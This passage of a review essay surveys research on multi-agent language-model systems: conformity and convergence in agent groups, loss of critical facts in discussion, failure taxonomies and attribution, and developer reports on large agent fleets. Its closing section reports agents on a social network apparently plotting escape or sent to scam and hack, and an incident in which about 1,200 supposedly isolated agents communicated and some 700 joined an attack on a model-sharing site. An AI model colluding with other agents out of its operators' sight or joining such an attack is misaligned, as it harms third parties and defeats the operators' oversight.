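A small change to the averaging model can split a group into camps. Assaad and colleagues describe a version by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause in which agents listen only to others whose opinions are close to their own. If four agents start at 2, 3, 8 and 9 and ignore anyone more than two points away, one pair ends up at 2.5 and the other at 8.5. The overall average stays at 5.5, so the group has split without polarising in the psychologists' sense.

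*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026) cites earlier simulations in which networks of language-model agents formed echo chambers and divided in ways that resembled human polarisation. But Pokharel and Dantu describe a 2024 study by Chuang and colleagues in which networked agents drifted towards an accurate consensus, and split only when their prompts gave them confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Whether camps form therefore seems to depend heavily on who the agents hear from and how they are told to treat disagreement. In Johnson's resource game, described earlier, a separate program sorted the agents into opposed "tribes", so those groups are not evidence that talking drives agents apart.

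The choice of measure also affects how united a group appears. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi et al. (2026) placed a minority of persistently biased agents in an otherwise neutral population. The agents' wording became very similar, even in some groups whose numerical opinions had moved only moderately. Judging those groups by their wording would have overestimated how far their opinions had shifted towards the minority's.

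These simulations can't show whether camps make agents worse at their work. According to *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, earlier research of this kind had not measured a group's performance on a task alongside its polarisation.

### More agreement than among people

The evidence that agents converge is much stronger. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 real group discussions with agents in place of the people. The groups were solving the Wason task, a logic puzzle with four cards. In the classic version, the cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, and the rule is that a vowel always has an even number on the back. Solvers must pick the cards that could prove the rule false. Most people fail to pick the correct pair, which is the vowel and the odd number.

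Each agent received the answer that one real participant had given before the discussion. The agents all ran on the same DeepSeek model, with extended reasoning in some runs. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in complete agreement, compared with 85.2% of the agent groups without reasoning and 95.6% with it.

Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but the choice was reasonable because about a fifth of the people never posted a message, while agents nearly always did. A silent person's unchanged answer can prevent a group from counting as unanimous. A second comparison, which used only answers people had submitted, gave almost the same gaps.

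Agreement was a poor indicator of accuracy. Shao also ran a version that kept the same logic but replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the agents couldn't rely on a memorised solution.

| Agents | Version | All agreed on the right cards | All agreed on wrong cards | Did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | classic | 54% | 32% | 14% |
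| Without reasoning | reworded | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| With reasoning | classic | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| With reasoning | reworded | 25% | 74% | 1% |

With reasoning, the groups agreed even more on the reworded puzzle than on the classic one, but three-quarters of them agreed on a wrong answer.

Shao then hid the agents' messages from one another on the classic puzzle. Without reasoning, complete agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on the discussion. With reasoning, it fell only from 100% to 91%, so little of that agreement can be conformity. The reasoning agents mostly abandoned the human answers they had been given and arrived at the same new answer separately.

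### Facts that disappear from the discussion

A group can also agree because its members have stopped mentioning what made the question difficult. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Deliberative Illusion*, using 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news stories on contested public issues. They broke each story into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if leaving it out could change a reader's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. The researchers checked which facts the agents still mentioned after each of three rounds.

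The table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned at the end, when all agents could read each other's messages.

| Model | Moral disputes | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

The largest losses, about 72%, occurred when GPT-4.1 agents discussed news and each could read messages from only some of the others. The agents' positions also became more alike over the same rounds.

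Some of this loss would happen without discussion, because agents tend to shorten their views when they restate them. GPT-4.1 agents that restated their views of the news for three rounds without hearing from anyone dropped 19.2% of critical facts, compared with 67.8% in a full discussion, so most of the loss came from interaction. A fact counts as lost if it is missing from the agents' latest statements, but an agent might still be able to recall it if asked.

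Wan and colleagues report even larger losses for individual agents, of 60.5% to 84.8%, but their measure overstates how much agents forget. It divides the number of facts an agent was given and still mentions by the total number of distinct facts it was given or now mentions. An agent that starts with four facts, keeps all four and learns four more from other agents scores 4/8, which counts as a 50% loss even though it forgot nothing.

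The facts that survived were more general than those that disappeared. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would give a misleading picture of the original story. It judged that they would in 31% of the moral disputes after one round and in 64.5% after three. This is only another model's opinion, but it is consistent with the loss of specific facts.

The effect of these losses on decisions is less clear. In a further test on moral cases with a generally accepted answer, groups reached the wrong verdict 19.2% of the time. The test used only cases that a single agent with all the facts had judged correctly, so groups could not do better than the single agent. On the contested stories, the majority's final position matched, in 59% to 76% of cases, the answer the model gave when asked directly, depending on the model and the arrangement. Because the agents had started from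 assigned positions, this suggests that discussion often returns them to their model's default answer.

The shrinking discussion also made it easier for false information to spread. Wan and colleagues put one agent with a made-up claim among truthful GPT-4.1 agents, and 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained the claim. GPT-4.1 had recognised all these claims as false when shown the full news story.

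### Majorities and authorities

Huang and colleagues tested whether agents conform to a majority and whether they defer to an agent with higher status. In their first experiment on majorities, seven agents relied on popular sources that repeated a false news story, while three checked specialist sources that corrected it. A summarising agent read all their reports and wrongly judged the story true in six of ten runs. But the majority's sources also had the most famous names and the most likes. No run reversed the group sizes, so the experiment can't show whether the size of the majority, the famous names or the likes persuaded the summariser.

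Their second experiment did reverse the numbers. Ten agents debated how to fix a phone that overheated. Analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow down the processor, while engineers who had read the phone's diagnostic logs wanted to patch its software. The experiment was designed so that the software patch was the right answer. The debate was judged by a moderator who had been given an initial preference for one plan.

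| Majority | Moderator's initial preference | Moderator's judgements in favour of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 analysts, 3 engineers | slow the processor | about 33% |
| 7 analysts, 3 engineers | patch | 50% |
| 3 analysts, 7 engineers | slow the processor | 72.5% |
| 3 analysts, 7 engineers | patch | 97.5% |

Changing the majority had about twice as much effect as changing the moderator's initial preference. A moderator that first preferred the patch, which was the right plan, chose the wrong plan in all four runs when it faced seven analysts. A moderator that first preferred slowing the processor switched to the patch in three of four runs when it faced seven engineers. Whether following the majority helped therefore depended on which side was larger. The percentages are only rough, since they don't fit the 16 judgements Huang and colleagues report collecting in each condition.

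Status had a stronger effect. In a medical test, five agents handled a case one after another. The second recommended the treatment in the guidelines. The third played a senior doctor, whom the researchers had told to reason badly, and recommended a different treatment. The fourth checked for errors and the fifth wrote the final plan. When the last two agents weren't told that the doctor was senior, they chose the right treatment in all ten runs. When their instructions emphasised the doctor's experience, they chose the wrong one in all ten, even though the same instructions warned that authorities can be mistaken. All twenty runs used the same clinical information, so the test shows how strong the effect can be, but not how often it would occur across different patients.

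Conformity of this kind may also explain some of the accuracy that teams lost in the debate experiments described earlier.

### Remedies

The three effects of discussion are not equally well established. Convergence appeared in experiments by Shao and by Wan and colleagues, across several model families. Camps have appeared in simulations, mainly where agents receive more messages from some agents than from others, or give some agents' messages more weight. Group polarisation, which the human research would lead one to expect, did not appear in Liu and colleagues' direct test. An operator therefore has more reason to worry that a panel of agents will agree too easily than that discussion will push it to an extreme position.

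Asking agents for a private answer first is easy, but it doesn't stop them from converging later. In the experiments by Pokharel and Dantu and by Shao, agents converged even though each had first answered privately. The benefit comes from saving those first answers, which lets the operator count them as votes, or see which agents changed their minds and ask what new evidence persuaded them. If the agents are copies of one reasoning model, even their private answers may be nearly identical.

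It is uncertain how much mixing different models helps a group retain facts. In Wan and colleagues' news discussions, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 mentioned 59.8% of critical facts after three rounds, while a group of three different GPT models mentioned 35.7%. The researchers conclude that diversity slows the loss, but groups of only Gemini or only Qwen kept more facts than the mixed group in every arrangement. Averaged across the three models, single-model groups mentioned 53% to 56%, so most of the mixed group's advantage over the GPT group probably came from including models that lose fewer facts.

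When Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, the agents held on to opposing positions for much longer but mentioned hardly any more of the facts. An operator who wants a real challenge to the majority may need to give an agent assigned to dissent a more specific job, such as listing the facts that the latest draft leaves out.

Removing seniority labels has the clearest support, although that support comes from a single medical scenario. Huang and colleagues also recommend requiring a minority report, so that evidence against the majority reaches whoever decides. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared ledger of evidence that agents must check before they agree. Neither group tested its proposal. A ledger would at least keep a fact available for the final decision even if every agent had stopped mentioning it.

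## Records of real runs and deployed fleets

Records of real work usually lack a single-agent baseline, but they can prove that something is possible. For example, one working compiler written by a fleet is enough to show that a fleet can write one. The records are also useful for seeing how runs go wrong.

Records of real runs are much weaker evidence about causes. Suppose an operator reads 40 failed team runs and finds a misunderstood message in 30 of them. This doesn't show that the misunderstandings caused the failures, because 40 successful runs might include 28 with a misunderstood message. Even if the successful runs had none, a single agent might have failed at the same jobs for a different reason.

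### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in transcripts from seven published multi-agent systems working on tasks such as programming and maths. Expert annotators first read about 150 transcripts without a fixed list of categories and grouped the problems they found. Annotators then labelled the same transcripts separately, compared their labels and revised the definitions until they mostly agreed.

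The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88. Two annotators would get that score if they agreed on 91% of labels and would have agreed on 25% by chance (0.66/0.75). This agreement is high, but the annotators had settled the definitions together, and newcomers would probably agree less often.

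The full set has 1,642 transcripts, too many to label by hand, so a language model (OpenAI's o1) applied the definitions. It matched the human labels 94% of the time, but most failures are absent from most transcripts, so a labeller that always answered "absent" would often match too. The model's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.77.

| Class | Failure modes and their shares of all labels | Total |
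|---|---|---|
| System design | repeating finished steps 15.7%, not knowing when to stop 12.4%, disobeying the task's requirements 11.8%, losing earlier conversation 2.8%, disobeying an assigned role 1.5% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | acting against one's own reasoning 13.2%, drifting off the task 7.4%, not asking for clarification 6.8%, restarting the conversation 2.2%, ignoring another agent's input 1.9%, withholding information 0.85% | 32.3% |
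| Checking the work | wrong checks 9.1%, missing or incomplete checks 8.2%, stopping too early 6.2% | 23.5% |

Ratliff's agents did not stop planning a company hike until their credit ran out. He later limited each agent's turns in meetings, but Science News reports that the agents often wasted those turns complimenting one another.

The name of the second class overstates how many failures come from poor teamwork. The class accounts for 32.3% of failures, but 20.6 percentage points of that are agents acting against their own reasoning or drifting off the task, which a single agent can also do. A single agent can also repeat itself or forget to check its work. The taxonomy therefore describes how teams fail, but mostly doesn't separate the failures that teamwork adds from those a single agent could also have.

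Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for less than 3% of labels. Yadav and colleagues and Wan and colleagues both found withheld or lost information to be much more common in their experiments. These researchers had given each agent its facts, so they could check what it left unsaid. Someone reading an ordinary transcript can easily miss an omission.

Some of the 14 modes also occur in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run does not show that it caused the failure.

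The shares changed only a little as the collection grew. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier version, based on just over 200 transcripts, put the three classes at 42%, 37% and 21%. The shares may differ more for other kinds of fleet. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that have different owners and keep private information from one another. It concludes that three of the 14 modes, including repeated steps, the most common one, don't arise when each agent holds its own context.

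Cemri and colleagues also tested whether fixing the problems they found would help. One system, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. The rate reached 40.6% when they changed the structure so that work went back for revision until a reviewing agent accepted it. On maths problems, the success rate of a different system running on GPT-4 rose from 84.8% to 89.8% with better instructions, but only to 85.5% with a new structure.

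These tests used the unmodified team as the control group. They show that design accounts for some of the failures, though even the better design failed at most of the programming tasks. They do not show whether one agent would have done as well as the repaired team.

### Deciding which step went wrong

To fix a team of agents, a developer needs to know which agent caused a run to fail, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines that step as the one with the earliest decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success.

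Suppose an agent working on the takeover report opens the wrong year's accounts at step 4, and a checking agent approves its figures at step 9. Correcting either step would have saved the report, so step 4, the earlier one, counts as the cause under the definition. A developer might still find it easier to improve the checker, which could also catch many other mistakes.

The researchers collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, all but one generated by a program. Three experts spent about 84 hours on 184 annotations, or about 27 minutes per annotation. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and discussed those until they agreed. They judged what a correction would have changed from the logs alone, without rerunning the corrected system.

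Language models did badly at the same job. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. On the one hand-built system, the best method found the right step in 8.8% of cases.

Researchers have since tried to get more reliable labels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses complete records of each run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the annotators' disagreements because a run may have more than one reasonable explanation. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built Who&When Pro by planting an error in each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the cases in which the error made the run fail. They therefore know the cause of each of the 12,326 resulting failures.

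Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *DeFA* (2026) reports that language models reading a log one step at a time found the exact step in 66% to 72% of the text cases in Who&When Pro, where the errors were planted, depending on the model. Its own method, which traces how each step depends on earlier ones, did better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in the original set of natural failures, the exact step is still much harder to identify than the agent responsible. A model that screened those logs directly found the right step in 19% of runs of the hand-built system and 29% of the others.

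Different models can also explain the same failure differently. *MAESTRO* (2026) found such disagreements when several models judged the same final answers against the same correct answers. It also reports that failed runs often finish without an error message, so there may be no obvious place to start looking for the cause.

The agents that took part in a run can help explain it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had each agent review the run privately and then vote on what had failed. This method did better than a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and test set, as long as the agents did not read one another's reviews first. This agrees with the experiments on discussion, where separate answers were often more useful than answers given after a conversation.

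At these error rates, automatic blame can help a developer find a fault faster, but a table of causes built from it would be unreliable.

### A research team that beat one agent

Developers' own reports cover larger fleets than the experiments do, and some include a comparison. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that directs a group of subagents as they search for information. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the leader and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided the work and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one item at a time, and failed.

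Anthropic doesn't give the number of questions, the actual scores or the number of tokens each side used. If the highest possible score was 100%, the single agent can't have scored more than 53%. A low baseline fits the finding that teams help most when one agent often fails, but it would also fit a test with many questions that divide well.

The team almost certainly used more computing. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. Kim and colleagues measured a similar overhead for orchestrated teams, although they counted turns rather than tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says multi-agent systems "work mainly because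 they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

A single agent with the same number of tokens might have closed some of the gap, but it would have had to fit its reading into one context window. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan outside its context window because its history is cut once it exceeds 200,000 tokens. Each subagent has its own window and returns only its main findings. Tran and Kiela's reasoning questions were too short to need multiple windows, so their results don't conflict with Anthropic's.

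The early versions had problems similar to those in the experiments on dividing work. The lead agent sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, and subagents distracted one another with too many updates. When the lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. Huang and colleagues saw the same duplication when they only partly specified roles.

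To fix this, the lead agent now gives each subagent more detailed instructions: an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear task boundaries. It also has rules for how many agents to use: one for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. The company reports that running subagents and their searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But the lead agent still waits for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search can delay all the others.

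Zou's Virtual Biotech is a larger fleet with a similar design. According to Science News, a chief scientific officer agent directs ten kinds of specialist agent, and another agent criticises their work. The system copies the specialists as needed, until thousands are working in parallel. They cleaned and organised records of 55,984 clinical trials, which agents can read about independently. This supports the view that large fleets suit such jobs, but without a comparison we can't tell what the chief or the critic added.

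### Fleets that write software

In June 2025, Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams of agents because it has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. Eight months later, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Carlini, described 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. There was no orchestrator, and each agent chose its own next problem and worked on its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a task by saving a small text file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second agent choose another.

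Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux operating system and passes 99% of most standard test suites. But the programs it produces run more slowly than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features frequently broke existing ones, so Carlini had to add stricter automatic tests.

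An outside expert's review is better evidence of the code's quality than its line count. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed and compared the code to a competent textbook implementation.

Having 16 agents became no better than having one when they moved from test suites to compiling Linux. With hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could take a different one. Compiling Linux was a single job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler, so that each agent met different bugs.

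This is close to a controlled comparison, since the model, the project and the number of agents stayed the same. The result matches the two-server experiment, in which similar agents made the same choice until something external made their situations differ. But the new test also revealed roughly which files contained a fault, which would have helped a single agent as well. The project shows what a team can do, but Carlini doesn't report a run with one Opus 4.6 agent and the same budget, so we can't tell whether a team was necessary.

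Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes much larger fleets at Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool. Cursor's engineers first had agents of equal status coordinate through one shared file, which an agent had to lock before claiming a task. Some agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three.

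Under Amdahl's law, 20 agents would perform this way if between 30% and 47% of the work had to be done by one agent at a time. Even a thousand agents would then have done no more than about three agents' worth of work. The compiler team also used locks but reported no such slowdown, probably because each lock covered a single task instead of a file that every agent needed.

Lin's team then tried optimistic concurrency control, which rejects a change if it was based on out-of-date information. Lin found it simpler and more robust than locks. Lyu and colleagues found it slower than making agents take turns, but they chose tasks that were certain to cause conflicts, and Lin doesn't report speeds, so the two results are compatible.

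Without a hierarchy, the agents still avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a whole feature. Cursor solved most of this by separating the roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, workers complete them without consulting one another, and a judge decides after each cycle whether to continue. An extra agent in charge of quality and conflicts created more delays than it removed, so the engineers dropped it.

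With this design, hundreds of agents worked for almost a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. A three-week rewrite of part of Cursor's own product passed its early checks but still needed careful review. Another agent made the product's video rendering 25 times faster, and the company accepted that change.

Lin doesn't say how much of the browser works, what it cost or how many other projects failed. Across all its projects, Cursor used trillions of tokens, hundreds of times the compiler's 2.1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Cursor credits both better models and the software that coordinates them. Lin thinks the wording of the instructions mattered more than either. Because the engineers changed all three during the projects, we can't tell from their record how much the hierarchy contributed.

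The compiler team had no hierarchy, and its agents don't seem to have shown the same timidity. Its test suites gave every agent a definite next problem, which may have partly replaced a planner. A port, meaning a translation of existing software to another language or system, offers similar guidance because the original shows what the new version should do. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner ported Bun, his program for running JavaScript, in 11 days with about 50 agent workflows. The port was a large success, but Sumner, like Carlini and Lin, was reporting on his own project.

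The large fleets may well waste work and still finish, which would explain why they seem to conflict with the CooperBench experiments, where coding agents did worse in threes and fours than in pairs. In CooperBench, one broken feature fails the whole task, whereas a fleet that runs for weeks can send another agent to repair the damage, and nobody counts the repairs against it. Companies that sell models or coding tools also have an obvious reason to publish the projects that finished.

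### Strain on services

A fleet's own records can show that contention occurs without showing how widespread it is. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes a catalogue of 63 failures in deployed systems, including agents stuck in loops, exhausted budgets and requests that agents retried without limit. It also cites studies of deployed databases in which agents overwrote one another's entries, read outdated ones and waited for locks. We would expect these failures from the load tests and the work on shared files, and the 11-agent incident that led to HiveMind is another example.

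A catalogue of failures can't give a failure rate because it doesn't include the total number of deployments. Sixty-three failures would be alarming among a hundred deployments but trivial among a million. The catalogue also records harm to the agents' owners, such as a large bill from an agent that retried all night, but the bill doesn't show whether anyone else's requests slowed down.

Researchers would need a service's own logs to show that agents strain a code host, a package registry (a library of ready-made software components) or a model provider. They would have to separate agents' requests from people's and compare refusals and delays before and after the agents arrived. Even then, growth in the number of human users might explain any increase. A better test would limit agents' traffic during randomly chosen hours and measure whether everyone else's requests got faster.

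### Agents in the open

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted attention because agents there seemed to have founded a religion and to be plotting to escape human control. People have since claimed that they wrote some of the most alarming posts themselves. Even when an agent wrote a post, its owner had probably told it what to say or how to behave, according to Science News. Michael Alexander Riegler, a researcher at Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo, found that many owners had sent their agents to scam or hack others. A shift towards extreme views on Moltbook would be poor evidence of group polarisation, because those views may have come from people.

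Ming Li, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, found that agents on Moltbook have little influence on one another. The site has no consistent leaders, and votes and comments don't change how the agents behave. This seems to contradict the experiments in which agents gave up their own answers after reading other agents' answers. The different tasks may explain this. In those experiments, researchers showed an agent the other answers and asked it to answer the same question again. An agent on Moltbook follows its owner's instructions and has no question to reconsider, and it may retain little from one visit to the next.

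If that explanation is right, agents that share a problem and a record of one another's messages should influence each other much more. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that in one incident some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Agents can evidently act as a team even when nobody set them up as one, so operators should check that separate runs cannot communicate before treating them as independent.
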